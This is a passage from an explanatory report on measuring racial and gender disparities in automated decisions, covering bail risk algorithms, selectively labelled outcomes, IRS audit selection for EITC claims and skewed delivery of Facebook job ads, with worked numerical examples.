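| Method | White misconduct rate | Black misconduct rate | Gap in judges' decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 33.8% | 40.0% | 5.4 points |
| Quadratic curve | 31.9% | 39.4% | 5.4 points |
| Local linear regression | 34.6% | 43.6% | 4.2 points |

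To check the method, the researchers used it to extrapolate the misconduct that a simple model predicted from defendants' records, which they already knew for everyone. The results were close to the true averages. The 95% confidence interval contained the true average for Black defendants and narrowly missed it for white defendants. This supports extrapolating risks that appear in the records, but reasons for detention that the records don't show could still make the line curve near a 100% release rate.

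The researchers also calculated the range of possible misconduct rates without extrapolating. If none of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct, the misconduct rates would be 20.4% for white defendants and 23.1% for Black defendants. If all of them would have, the rates would be 43.7% and 53.6%. These ranges overlap too much to tell from the overall records which group has the higher base rate.

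The ranges are narrower for lenient judges, because fewer outcomes are missing. At a release rate of 90%, only a tenth are missing, so the range for each group is ten points wide. The gap in judges' decisions must then be between 4 and 7 points, compared with 2 to 9 points at a release rate of 80%. These bounds still depend on the adjustment for place and time, since some judges' release rates exceed 90% only after it is applied. The bounds also apply only to the judges, and estimating the algorithm's gap requires extrapolating ρ as well.

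The judges' gap would disappear only if misconduct were much more common among Black defendants than estimated. If the misconduct rate is 34.6% among white defendants, it would have to be 51.6% among Black defendants, close to the highest value consistent with the data.

The measure of misconduct includes new arrests, which are a flawed record of new crimes. If police are more likely to catch Black offenders, the researchers will have overestimated Black defendants' misconduct and underestimated the disparity against them. If police are less likely to catch Black offenders, as they were for some violent crimes in other states, both errors are reversed. The researchers found a similar disparity when they counted only failures to appear in court as misconduct. This check is especially useful because, under New York law, judges were supposed to consider only that risk when setting bail.

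### Defendants at the margin of release

An auditor can also use differences in leniency between judges to compare only marginal defendants, those a judge is barely willing to release. This can help avoid the inframarginality that affects hit rates in police searches. In *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Yang (2018) estimated how often police in Miami and Philadelphia rearrested such defendants before their cases ended.

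Suppose two judges each see 100 similar white defendants. The stricter judge releases 70, and police rearrest 14 of them. The more lenient judge releases 80, and police rearrest 18. The ten extra releases led to four extra rearrests, so the rearrest rate among marginal defendants, those whom only the lenient judge would release, is 40%. The rate among everyone the lenient judge releases is 22.5%. This calculation assumes that the lenient judge releases everyone the stricter judge would. If the judges disagree about who is dangerous, the extra rearrests may not come from the ten extra people.

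Marginal white defendants were 22 to 23 percentage points more likely to be rearrested than marginal Black defendants, which suggests that judges released white defendants at higher levels of risk. A simple comparison of averages suggested, if anything, bias against white defendants. The gap in rearrest rates between marginal defendants appeared among both white and Black judges, and it was larger among inexperienced and part-time judges. Arnold and colleagues attribute it to stereotypes that exaggerate the danger of releasing Black defendants, rather than to animus.

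Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy (2020), in *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making*, object that misconduct rates among marginal defendants can differ by race even if the judge is unbiased. In the model that Arnold and colleagues use, a judge may see more benefit in releasing some defendants than others for reasons unrelated to race. Suppose a judge releases anyone with a job whose risk is at most 40% and anyone without a job whose risk is at most 20%. If three-quarters of marginal white defendants have jobs but only a quarter of marginal Black defendants do, their misconduct rates will be 35% and 25%. The test would therefore indicate bias against Black defendants, even though the judge would treat a white and a Black defendant with the same job status and risk identically.

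The test can also miss bias. If the judge set both limits ten points lower for Black defendants, and the two groups' shares with jobs were swapped, the rate at the margin would be 25% in both groups.

Canay and colleagues show that the test becomes valid if only risk and race can change a judge's decision. This assumption would rule out mistakes about risk that depend on a defendant's speech or clothing, even if those mistakes had nothing to do with race. It also implies that the misconduct rate at the margin should rise steadily as judges release more people, but the estimates for Miami and Philadelphia do not appear to show this.

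In *What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making*, Hull (2021) replied by changing the definition of bias. Hull starts with a judge who ranks defendants by an accurate prediction of misconduct, which may use race, and applies one threshold to everyone. If the threshold is 30%, 30% of marginal defendants in each group will commit misconduct. Unequal rates therefore show that the judge is departing from this rule, and Hull calls any such departure racial bias. The cause could be animus, a false stereotype or the pursuit of a goal the law did not set.

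The two papers agree on what the judge who favours people with jobs does, but that judge is unbiased by Canay and colleagues' definition and biased by Hull's. The gap in Miami and Philadelphia is good evidence that judges were not just applying one threshold to accurate predictions of risk, but weaker evidence that they would have decided differently had a defendant's race alone been different.

Equal misconduct rates at the margin would not prove equal treatment either, because Hull's accurate judge can still release Black defendants less often than white defendants with the same misconduct potential. Arnold and colleagues fitted a more detailed model to the New York data and found both racial bias and this kind of accurate statistical discrimination. There is less to dispute with an algorithm that has one cut-off, because it uses only its own risk score, but an auditor would still lack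 outcomes for people near the cut-off whom judges detained.

### Removing the disparity from the inputs

The four-number method measures a disparity without showing where it comes from. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025), in *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, trace it to the inputs and propose a way to remove it. They consider linear models, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results. The racial gap in risk scores, among people with the same misconduct potential, is then:

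(gap in input 1 × weight 1) + (gap in input 2 × weight 2) + …

Each input gap also compares Black and white defendants with the same misconduct potential. Suppose that, among such defendants, Black defendants are ten percentage points more likely to have a felony conviction, and a conviction adds eight points to the risk score. This input then contributes 0.8 points to the gap in scores. To remove that contribution, the researchers would subtract 0.1 from the conviction variable for every Black defendant, so a conviction counts as 0.9 instead of 1 and no conviction as −0.1 instead of 0. They do this for every input and then recalculate the weights. They estimate the input gaps by extrapolating across judges, as before.

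In a September 2024 draft, they applied the method to a model with 12 common inputs. The conventional version, trained on released defendants, scored Black defendants 2.5 points (8%) higher than white defendants with the same misconduct potential. The adjusted version eliminated that gap and reduced mean squared error, a standard measure of inaccuracy, by 12.1%.

The researchers call this a rare "free lunch", but the gain in accuracy came from correcting for selective labels. That correction alone reduced the error by about 12.5% and barely changed the racial gap. Removing the gap then made the model slightly less accurate. The researchers also calculated the errors from the same extrapolated averages they used to build the corrected models, so the improvement has not been checked against the behaviour of detained defendants.

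This approach also raises a legal problem. Subtracting a fixed amount from each input for every Black defendant has the same effect as subtracting a fixed amount from their final scores. An algorithm that does this uses race explicitly, which may count as disparate treatment, while the conventional algorithm may have an unlawful disparate impact. The researchers acknowledge that the law is unclear.

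### Finding a better rule without guessing the outcomes

A court or regulator may not need to know the exact size of a disparity if someone can show that a less discriminatory alternative would work as well. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) sets out when selectively labelled data are enough to show this without assumptions about how judges chose whom to release.

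Their approach assumes that the existing algorithm was right about every person whose outcome is missing. If an alternative still makes fewer mistakes in both groups, and its decision rates differ between the groups by no more than the existing algorithm's do, then the alternative is better whatever the missing outcomes are.

Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants, of whom judges released 700. Among those 700, the existing algorithm makes 200 mistakes and an alternative makes 120. The two algorithms disagree about 50 of the 300 detained defendants. Even if the existing algorithm is right about all 50, the alternative makes 30 fewer mistakes overall in each group, so it is more accurate. If they disagreed about 100 detained defendants, the alternative could make up to 20 more mistakes than the existing algorithm, and the comparison would be inconclusive.

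Liu and colleagues prove that if the data rule out the existing algorithm as a best available compromise between accuracy and fairness, then there is a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups, whatever the missing outcomes were. They also show how to find the alternative with the largest guaranteed improvement. The proof requires that, for every kind of defendant in the records, some of those released committed misconduct and some did not.

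The result depends partly on defining fairness as statistical parity, which an auditor can calculate from decision rates alone, so that only the accuracy of the algorithms is uncertain. An auditor cannot use the test to check whether the 7.9-point gap is right, because that gap compares people with the same misconduct potential.

To get exact estimates, or to use other measures of fairness, Liu and colleagues assume that outcomes are missing at random. This means that released and detained defendants with the same recorded characteristics were equally likely to commit misconduct. The assumption is hard to defend for bail, because judges see defendants by video and may respond to things that are not recorded. It would be more believable if decisions had been made by a fixed rule that used only the recorded data and still released some defendants of every kind.

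## US tax audits: finding the base rate by checking people at random

No New York judge released everyone, so researchers had to extrapolate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, deals with the problem of selective labels more directly. Besides auditing returns that look suspicious, it audited about 13,500 to 15,500 randomly chosen returns a year from 2010 to 2014. These random audits show how often people make mistakes even on returns that the agency's software doesn't flag.

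### How the IRS selects returns

The dispute is mainly about people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which tops up the income of low and middle earners. If the credit is larger than the tax a person owes, the IRS pays them the difference. In 2014 the maximum was $496 for a claimant without children and $6,143 for one with three or more. A child counts only if the claimant is a relative and lives with the child for more than half the year. Someone who helps support an unmarried partner's child generally cannot claim for that child. Estimates put the share of improper EITC payments at around 25%.

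The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, describes the selection process in *Tax Enforcement* (2024). A system called the Dependent Database compares each return with child-support and custody records and a register that links newborns to their parents, then flags returns that break certain rules. A second system, which the trade publication FedScoop says uses data mining and machine learning, gives the flagged returns a risk score. In 2014 the Dependent Database picked about three-quarters of the EITC returns that the IRS audited, without human review. The IRS conducts nearly all these audits by post and usually withholds the refund until the audit ends.

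The IRS does not record taxpayers' race, and its selection process uses neither race nor address. Race therefore has no direct effect on the automated decision, but claimants whose returns are equally wrong could still face different overall audit rates by race.

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2025) estimated that the IRS audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. They used about 148 million returns for 2014 and 780,000 ordinary audits.

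| | Black taxpayers | Other taxpayers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, lower estimate | 1.24% | 0.43% | 2.9 |
| Everyone, upper estimate | 1.71% | 0.36% | 4.7 |
| EITC claimants, lower estimate | 2.99% | 1.04% | 2.9 |
| EITC claimants, upper estimate | 3.73% | 0.85% | 4.4 |

Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the EITC, and the IRS audits claimants more often than other taxpayers, but this explains only part of the gap. In the researchers' preferred calculation, differences among EITC claimants account for 70 to 73% of it. Other reasonable ways of dividing up the gap put that share between 32% and 83%.

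### Inferring race from names and addresses

The estimates are ranges because the researchers did not know anyone's race either, a problem that companies such as Meta also face when they test their products. They calculated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from the person's first name, surname and neighbourhood. This assumes that the three are unrelated among people of the same race, which is probably false. But when the researchers used neighbourhood alone, they found a gap in audit rates of 0.7 to 1.7 percentage points, similar to the 0.8 to 1.3 points in the main analysis.

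Call the probability *b*, and let *Y* be 1 if the IRS audited the return and 0 if it did not. One way to estimate the gap, the probabilistic estimator, divides each audit between the groups in proportion to *b*:

(sum of *bY* ÷ sum of *b*) − (sum of (1 − *b*)*Y* ÷ sum of (1 − *b*))

The other, the linear estimator, fits a straight line to audit rates at different values of *b*. Its estimate is the line's height at *b* = 1, where everyone is Black, minus its height at *b* = 0, where nobody is.

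Suppose a town has two neighbourhoods with 1,000 taxpayers each.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Black taxpayers | 800, of whom 44 audited | 200, of whom 8 audited |
| Other taxpayers | 200, of whom 6 audited | 800, of whom 12 audited |
| Overall audit rate | 5% | 2% |

The true audit rates are 5.2% for Black taxpayers and 1.8% for others, a gap of 3.4 points. Researchers who know only each neighbourhood's racial mix and overall audit rate cannot calculate this gap. The probabilistic estimator assigns 80% of North's 50 audits and 20% of South's 20 audits to Black taxpayers. That gives 44 audits among 1,000 Black taxpayers, or 4.4%, against 2.6% for others, so the estimated gap is 1.8 points. This is too low because Black taxpayers in each neighbourhood are audited more often than their neighbours. The linear estimator uses a line through the two neighbourhoods, along which the audit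 rate rises by three points as the Black share rises by 60 points. Extending the line to all-Black and no-Black neighbourhoods gives rates of 6% and 1%, a gap of 5 points. This is too high because both groups are audited more often in North than in South, and the estimator counts that difference as part of the racial gap.

If *D* is the true gap and *B* is 1 for a Black taxpayer and 0 for anyone else, the errors are:

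probabilistic estimate = *D* − E[Cov(*Y*, *B* | *b*)] ÷ Var(*B*)

linear estimate = *D* + E[Cov(*Y*, *b* | *B*)] ÷ Var(*b*)

The covariance in the first line is positive if Black taxpayers face more audits than other people with the same *b*. The second is positive if, among people of the same race, those with a higher *b* face more audits. When both are positive, the true gap lies between the two estimates. In the example, each error happens to be 1.6 points. If one covariance is positive and the other negative, both estimates err in the same direction and the true gap lies outside the range between them.

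To check the signs, the researchers matched tax returns to voter registrations in North Carolina, where most voters had stated their race. Both covariances were positive for taxpayers as a whole and for EITC claimants. For people who did not claim the EITC, the second covariance could not be distinguished from zero, so the upper estimate for them may not be a true upper limit. Records from six other states gave similar results. The matched records also showed the true gap for North Carolina's EITC claimants, which was 1.8 points. The researchers' estimates for this group, after they corrected the race probabilities, were 1.2 and 2.6 points.

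The match covered only 47% of North Carolina's taxpayers, and people who move often or do not vote are easy to miss. The researchers reweighted the sample to resemble the country, but reweighting can correct only for characteristics in the records. Without the assumption about signs, the researchers could not have ruled out from the same data that the IRS audits Black taxpayers less than others.

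### What the random audits found

In a random audit, examiners go through the return almost line by line, while an ordinary EITC audit usually covers a few items. Elzayn and colleagues combined 71,878 random audits from five years and weighted them, because the IRS samples some kinds of return more heavily than others.

They first asked whether the IRS treats people differently when they have underreported their taxes by the same amount. Underreporting here includes both undeclared income and overclaimed credits. For each group, the calculation is:

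audit rate at a given amount = group's audit rate × (share of audited members at that amount) ÷ (share of all members at that amount)

Suppose the IRS's ordinary audits cover 3% of a group and find that 20% of the people audited underreported by more than $5,000. To calculate the audit rate among everyone in the group who underreported by that much, we also need their share of the whole group, which only random audits can supply. If that share is 10%, the audit rate among them is 3% × 20% ÷ 10%, or 6%.

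Black EITC claimants tended to underreport by larger amounts than other claimants. But the researchers also sorted claimants into 11 bands by the amount they underreported, and found that the IRS audited Black claimants more often in every band. Differences in total underreporting therefore do not explain the gap in audit rates.

Auditing the EITC returns with the most underreporting would select Black claimants less often than others, whereas the IRS audits Black claimants more often. The researchers tested this because the IRS audits fewer than 1.5% of EITC returns, and the bands may be too broad to show whether Black claimants are overrepresented among the very worst cases. They treated the randomly audited returns as if they were the whole population and chose the 1.45% with the most underreporting. They call this rule an oracle because no agency could know the amounts in advance. It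 would audit 0.74% of Black claimants and 1.63% of others.

### Which errors should count

The results change if the aim is to catch overclaimed credits instead of all underreported tax. The researchers also trained models to predict each kind of error from information the IRS has before an audit. Each rule below selects about 1.45% of EITC claimants, and the figures use the lower estimate of the racial gap.

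| Rule for choosing returns | Black claimants | Other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| IRS practice in 2014 | 2.99% | 1.04% |
| Most underreported tax, actual | 0.74% | 1.63% |
| Most underreported tax, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest credit overclaims, actual | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest credit overclaims, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% |

Looking for overclaimed credits and looking for total underreported tax lead auditors to different people. Among the returns with the largest overclaims, 80% listed a child the claimant was not entitled to claim. These mistakes are more common among Black claimants (27%, against 16% of others), perhaps partly because fewer Black parents are married and the rules are harder to apply to unmarried families. Among the returns with the most underreported tax, 86% hid business income. Some of these people earn a lot and qualify for the credit only because they declare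 so little, and they are disproportionately not Black. Overclaimed credits cannot exceed the maximum credit, but hidden income has no such limit, so returns that hide income dominate any ranking by total underreporting.

Random audits can therefore show how common each kind of error is, but not which kind should decide who is audited. By either measure, though, Black claimants are audited too often. A group's base rate here is the share of its members who are among the 1.45% of claimants with the largest errors. For credit overclaims, the base rate is 2.31% for Black claimants and 1.23% for other claimants, a ratio of 1.9. The IRS audits Black claimants at 2.9 times the rate of others, which is about 1.5 times the disparity that the base rates would justify. For total underreporting, the base-rate ratio is only 0.45, so the audit disparity is about 6 times what the base rates would justify.

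Even the excess of 1.5 may be hard for the IRS to reduce, because nobody can predict overclaims perfectly. The researchers' own model for predicting overclaims produced nearly the same gap as the IRS did. Among claimants who did not have one of the largest overclaims, the model wrongly selected 2.2% of Black claimants and 0.9% of others.

Poor records may contribute to the racial gap in audits. The birth records available to the IRS do not identify the father for 54% of the children whom Black claimants list, compared with 37% for other claimants. Software that relies on those records will have more trouble confirming that a Black father is entitled to claim his child. This fits the finding that, among unmarried men who claim dependents, the audit rate is more than four percentage points higher for Black men than for other men. The researchers also tested a stand-in for the IRS's confidential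 model. When they removed six inputs whose distributions differed markedly by race, the stand-in's racial gap shrank substantially and it still detected about as much underreporting. This is encouraging, but it is less certain that the IRS could do the same with its own model.

### Revenue and cost

The two prediction models also differ in what they would find and what they would cost each year.

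| | Targets overclaimed credits | Targets all underreported tax |
|---|---|---|
| Returns with substantial business income | 3% | 93% |
| Underreporting detected | $2.3 billion | $4.1 billion |
| Examiners' time | $13 million | $134 million |
| Examiners' time, higher estimate | $113 million | $408 million |

Costs rise because auditing an EITC return with substantial business income takes about $370 of examiners' time, against $23 for other EITC returns. Elzayn and colleagues point out that the extra $1.8 billion detected far exceeds the extra cost. This is a good argument for changing the target if the IRS can hire more examiners. It is much weaker if the budget is fixed, because the credit-focused audits detect roughly $180 per dollar of examiners' time and the others about $30. The first few business audits would presumably detect more than the average, but the IRS would still have to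 audit far fewer people. The amounts detected are what examiners would recommend, before appeals and unpaid bills.

The agency could also change the target without shifting to expensive audits. When the researchers kept the share of audits that went to business returns at its current level, targeting total underreporting selected more Black claimants than it did without that limit, but the racial gap was still smaller than under the IRS's actual practice.

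The IRS has other reasons besides cost to concentrate on credits. Overclaimed credits are a long-standing political concern, and federal law requires agencies to measure improper payments. But Congress does not require the IRS to put overclaimed credits ahead of other kinds of underreporting. The priority is a policy choice, and it affects the racial gap even though it could have been made without considering race.

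### How far to trust the random audits

The comparison of the worst cases uses only a small part of the random audit sample. Even if all 71,878 returns had claimed the EITC and counted equally, 1.45% of them would be only about 1,040 returns. The linear method's estimate of the number of Black claimants in the top 1% for hidden business income was slightly below zero, which is impossible. The difference between the two targets is large enough to be clear despite this imprecision, but finer comparisons may not be reliable.

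The guarantee that the truth lies between the two race estimates also does not automatically extend to the comparison by amount underreported, which multiplies and divides several estimates. The linear version gave similar results, which is reassuring but not proof.

Audits can also overstate errors when taxpayers do not reply. Among audits selected using the Dependent Database, the IRS closed 25 to 36% from 2017 to 2022 because the taxpayer did not respond. It normally disallows the claim when this happens, although some of these taxpayers were probably entitled to the money. IRS officials told GAO that Black taxpayers were less likely to respond. These figures are for ordinary audits, but random audits would have the same weakness wherever examiners counted a missing reply as an error.

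Suppose an agency checks 1,000 random claimants in each of groups A and B, and 200 in each have overclaimed. Another 100 eligible people in A and 50 in B do not reply, and the agency counts them as overclaiming, so it records error rates of 30% and 25%. If the agency's software selects people in A 1.2 times as often as people in B, the excess will appear to be 1 when it is really 1.2. Unequal nonresponse like this makes a racial gap look more justified than it is, so correcting for it would strengthen the case against the IRS. The officials also said they had estimated that nonresponse exaggerates noncompliance to a similar degree for Black taxpayers and others. To avoid relying on that estimate, an analyst could calculate the excess twice, once counting everyone who did not reply as eligible and once counting them all as ineligible.

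Examiners can also miss errors, even in a line-by-line audit. Elzayn and colleagues expect this to matter little for EITC claimants, because earlier research found that missed errors are concentrated among people with very high incomes. But cash earnings from a small business are hard to trace at any income level. If examiners missed some of these earnings, and the people hiding the most were disproportionately not Black, the random audits would understate underreporting by non-Black claimants and make the gap look more justified than it is. A bigger worry is that examiners may be stricter or more lenient with one race, and choosing returns at random doesn't prevent that.

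### What the IRS has changed

The IRS commissioner acknowledged the racial disparity in 2023, and the agency's researchers have confirmed it. GAO's review the following year found that the IRS judged its software mainly by the no-change rate, the share of audits that end with no change to the return. A low rate is supposed to mean that the software finds people who broke the rules. But the IRS also counts an audit as a "change" when it closes the case because the taxpayer did not reply. Since the IRS uses past results to plan future audits, it could select people who are unlikely to answer letters. GAO also found that some risk scores varied by sex and dated from 2001. The IRS agreed to all six of GAO's recommendations, including calculating the rate without the no-reply cases, but GAO still listed all six as open after the IRS's January 2025 updates.

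The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which oversees the IRS, described the agency's response in *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025). The division that handles most EITC audits started 86,521 in the 2024 fiscal year, down 53% from 183,607 the year before. The IRS also introduced a new scoring model and planned two trials of machine learning. One predicts whether people are eligible for credits. The other looks for false business expenses on returns that claim those credits, partly to test the Stanford-led researchers' finding about targets.

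Cutting the number of audits reduces how many Black claimants are audited, but it doesn't necessarily make the selection fairer. If a 53% cut had applied equally to both groups in 2014, the audit rate would have fallen from 2.99% to about 1.41% for Black claimants and from 1.04% to about 0.49% for other claimants. The gap in percentage points would have roughly halved, but Black claimants would still have been 2.9 times as likely to be audited.

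TIGTA found that the IRS had set no measurable goal for reducing the disparity. IRS officials said that people with similar levels of noncompliance should face similar audit risk, but it was unclear how they would measure noncompliance by race. The random audits already offer a way to measure it. The IRS would also have to specify the kind of noncompliance, because a goal based on overclaimed credits would permit a gap that a goal based on total underreporting would not. The IRS agreed to monitor the demographics of its audits every year.

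### Random checks on welfare claims

Welfare agencies that use models to look for fraud could also check people at random. The benefits agency flagged 200 of 1,000 people in group A and 100 of 1,000 in group B, and half the flags in each group were right. Because it investigated only the people it had flagged, the excess could be anywhere from about 0.11 to 19. Suppose it also investigates 100 random people from the 800 it did not flag in A and 100 from the 900 it did not flag in B, and finds five cases of fraud in each sample. The estimated fraud rates are then 14% in A (100 flagged cases plus 5% of 800) and 9.5% in B (50 plus 5% of 900). A's flag rate is 2 times B's and its estimated fraud rate is about 1.47 times B's, so the estimated excess is 2 ÷ 1.47, or about 1.4.

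Five cases are too few to support a confident estimate. Combining the extremes of the 95% confidence intervals for the two samples gives an excess of between about 0.7 and 2.7, so the agency still could not say which group its tool over-flags. But 200 extra investigations would have ruled out most of the original range, and each further batch would narrow it more. These investigations would burden many people who have done nothing wrong, since they make up most of those selected. An agency can reduce that burden by continuing payments during random checks, which would also avoid punishing people who are slow to reply.

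## Job advertisements on Facebook: cancelling out differences in qualification

The IRS can measure how often taxpayers make mistakes by examining randomly chosen returns. But if Facebook shows a job advertisement mostly to men, an outside auditor would need to know how many qualified men and women were using the site while the ad ran to judge whether this is unequal treatment, and nobody outside the company can count them. Researchers have designed an experiment in which those numbers cancel out. The US Justice Department instead agreed with Facebook's owner, Meta, on which population to compare an ad's audience with.

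### How Facebook chooses who sees an ad

An advertiser chooses a target audience, a budget and an objective, such as clicks or job applications. Each time someone in the audience opens Facebook, the ads aimed at that person compete in an automated auction. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula for an ad's value in the auction:

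total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely the person is to do what the advertiser wants. Suppose the bid is $10 per click, the quality score is worth $0.05, and Meta predicts that a man has a 2% chance of clicking and a woman a 1% chance. The ad is then worth $0.25 for the man and $0.15 for the woman. If the best rival ad is worth $0.20 for both, only the man sees the job ad.

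A job ad can reach a mostly male audience for many reasons. The advertiser may have targeted men, or more men may have been online that day. Rival advertisers may have bid more to reach women. More of the qualified people may have been men, or men may have been more likely to click. Patterns in its training data may also have led Meta's model to predict that men would click.

*Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) describes a 2019 study in which Ali, Sapiezynski and co-authors ruled out some of these causes. They placed Facebook ads for jobs such as lumberjack and taxi driver, and targeted audiences balanced by gender and race. Facebook still delivered the ads to skewed audiences. The study found that neither targeting nor competition from other advertisers caused the skew, which left Facebook's own delivery algorithm. But Facebook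 could have replied that the algorithm was finding qualified people, and that more men than women are qualified to be lumberjacks. Title VII, the US law against employment discrimination, allows preferences based on qualifications a job really requires, although it is unclear whether the law covers advertising platforms.

### Two similar jobs, advertised at once

To test that defence, Imana and colleagues ran two ads at the same time, to the same audience, for jobs with similar requirements but different workforces. Drivers for the pizza chain Domino's are mostly men, while more than half of the drivers for Instacart, a grocery delivery service, are women. The share of women among qualified people online is the same for both ads, whatever that share is, and so is the competition from other advertisers. If the platform considers only qualifications, both ads should reach the same share of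 women.

The odds that a viewer is a woman equal the odds that a qualified person online is a woman, multiplied by how many times as readily the platform shows the ad to qualified women as to qualified men. Suppose the platform shows the Domino's ad equally readily to both, but shows the Instacart ad 1.5 times as readily to women. If half the qualified people online are women, the Domino's audience will be 50% female and the Instacart audience 60%. If only a fifth are women, the figures will be 20% and 27%. In both cases, the odds for the Instacart ad are 1.5 times those for the Domino's ad, because the unknown share of women among qualified people cancels out. The unknown mix of drivers at risk of a stop cancels out in the same way when researchers compare stops in daylight with stops in darkness.

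Any bias common to both ads cancels out too. If half the qualified people online are women and the platform shows both ads half as readily to women as to men, each audience will be 33% female and the auditor will find no difference between them. An auditor can therefore use paired ads to show that a platform treats two jobs differently, but not that it treats either one fairly.

The researchers chose three pairs of employers.

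| Job | Employer with fewer women | Employer with more women |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (2% of drivers) | Instacart (over 50% of drivers) |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (19% of all staff) | Netflix (35% of technical staff) |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive (18% in car dealerships) | Reeds Jewelers (62% in jewellery shops) |

They drew their audiences from North Carolina voter records, with roughly equal numbers of men and women, and repeated each experiment on three different audiences. Facebook reports the gender of an ad's viewers, but LinkedIn, which they also tested, reports only viewers' locations. They had built the audiences with men from one half of the state's counties and women from the other half, so on LinkedIn they could infer a viewer's gender from the county.

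If *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the shares of women among the *n*₁ and *n*₂ impressions (showings) of the two ads, and *s* is the share in both combined, the test statistic is:

*Z* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) ÷ √[*s*(1 − *s*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

The researchers counted a difference as significant if *Z* was above 1.96, which corresponds to 95% confidence.

### Different results on Facebook and LinkedIn

On Facebook, the difference was significant in all nine trials. The Instacart ad reached a larger share of women than the Domino's ad, and the Netflix ad a larger share than the Nvidia ad, as one would expect from the gender makeup of the companies' workforces. For the sales jobs, *Z* was 11 or more. The formula treats impressions as independent, but they aren't if Facebook shows the same person an ad repeatedly. Even if everyone saw each ad twice, so that the real sample was half as large, a *Z* of 11 would fall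 only to about 8.

These ads used an objective that favours people likely to act on them, such as by applying, so Facebook could have blamed the gaps on the advertiser's choice of objective. The researchers repeated the experiment with an objective that only maximises the number of people who see the ad. The gaps shrank, but seven of the nine remained significant. The choice of objective seems to explain some of the skew, and Facebook's own decisions the rest.

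On LinkedIn, only one of the nine trials, an ad for sales jobs, showed a significant difference, and the paper describes its direction inconsistently. Nine independent tests at this significance level would produce at least one significant result by chance alone about 37% of the time. The researchers reasonably concluded that they had found no evidence of skew on LinkedIn.

The lack of a statistically significant skew on LinkedIn doesn't show that LinkedIn has none. In one trial, women received 233 of the 474 Domino's impressions with a known gender (49.2%) and 232 of the 426 Instacart impressions (54.5%). The difference is in the direction the researchers had predicted but is not significant (*Z* = 1.59). Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 point in the opposite direction to 12 points in the predicted direction. With samples this small, the test would miss a true gap of 6.5 points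 about half the time. In the corresponding trial for software engineers, the gap was half a point.

LinkedIn also hides the county when two or fewer people there have seen an ad, so the researchers could not determine the viewer's gender for 31 to 44% of the impressions in these trials. The hidden share was similar for both ads in each pair, so it probably made the estimates less precise without favouring either ad. The LinkedIn results are good evidence against gaps as large as the biggest ones on Facebook, but weak evidence against small ones. They also cannot reveal a bias that affects both ads in a pair equally.

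### Are the paired jobs really alike?

The argument from the Facebook results depends on the two jobs in each pair attracting equally qualified people. That assumption is most convincing for the drivers. Engineers at Nvidia and Netflix may need different specialities, and selling cars may call for different experience from selling jewellery. The engineering jobs were also in the San Francisco area, across the country from the audience, though this was true of both ads. Hidden differences in qualifications are unlikely to explain all three results, since each difference would have to favour women at the employer that already had more of them.

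The evidence about the workforces is uneven. The figure for Domino's comes from a gender pay gap report by the chain's British business, while the ads were for jobs in North Carolina. The test can tolerate some imprecision, though, because it only requires one workforce to be more male than the other.

Interest is harder to rule out than qualifications. Women who could do both driving jobs might still prefer delivering groceries, perhaps because of the hours or to avoid taking pizzas to strangers late at night. The Facebook ads also carried the employer's logo or a picture of its office, and some used text from the real job description. The researchers got similar results for the engineering jobs when they used generic headlines, but viewers could still recognise the employer. If women were more likely to click on the Instacart ad, an algorithm that predicted clicks accurately would show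 it to more women.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women are equally qualified for both jobs, but 20 of the women and 10 of the men would consider working for Instacart. If Facebook showed the Instacart ad to exactly those 30 people, two-thirds of the audience would be women. Equally qualified men and women would see the ad at different rates, but those who were also interested would see it at the same rate. Imana and colleagues argue that preferences unrelated to qualifications may not be a lawful reason for skewed delivery, even if using them increases engagement. Their results support the conclusion that qualifications don't explain the skew on Facebook, but they do not show that Facebook misjudged what people wanted.

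However, an algorithm cannot observe interest directly. It predicts what a woman will do partly from what similar people did before, and those people could click only on ads they had seen. A woman who would have liked the Domino's job may never learn about it. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, recommends asking users what they want to see in ads for economic opportunities and acting on the answers, instead of relying on a platform's judgement of what is relevant. The answers would also give auditors a better record of interest to compare with delivery.

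### A comparison population set by settlement

In June 2022 the US government sued Meta, alleging that it discriminated in the delivery of housing ads, and settled the case at the same time. The Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), in which Meta denied wrongdoing, required the company to build what became the Variance Reduction System. The system adjusts the delivery of housing ads so that their audiences are closer to an agreed comparison population. Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) announced that the system had launched for housing ads and that Meta planned to extend it voluntarily to employment and credit ads.

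The comparison population is the eligible audience, meaning everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting choices and has seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. It includes people whether or not they are qualified for the opportunity or interested in it. The agreement does not count these people equally, but weights each one by the number of ads they saw in those 30 days:

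eligible ratio = past impressions received by the group's eligible members ÷ past impressions received by everyone eligible

delivery ratio = this ad's impressions shown to the group ÷ all of this ad's impressions

The variance, which is not the statistical measure of the same name, is the absolute difference between these two ratios, summed across groups and halved. It is roughly the share of impressions that Meta would have to move between groups to match the eligible ratios.

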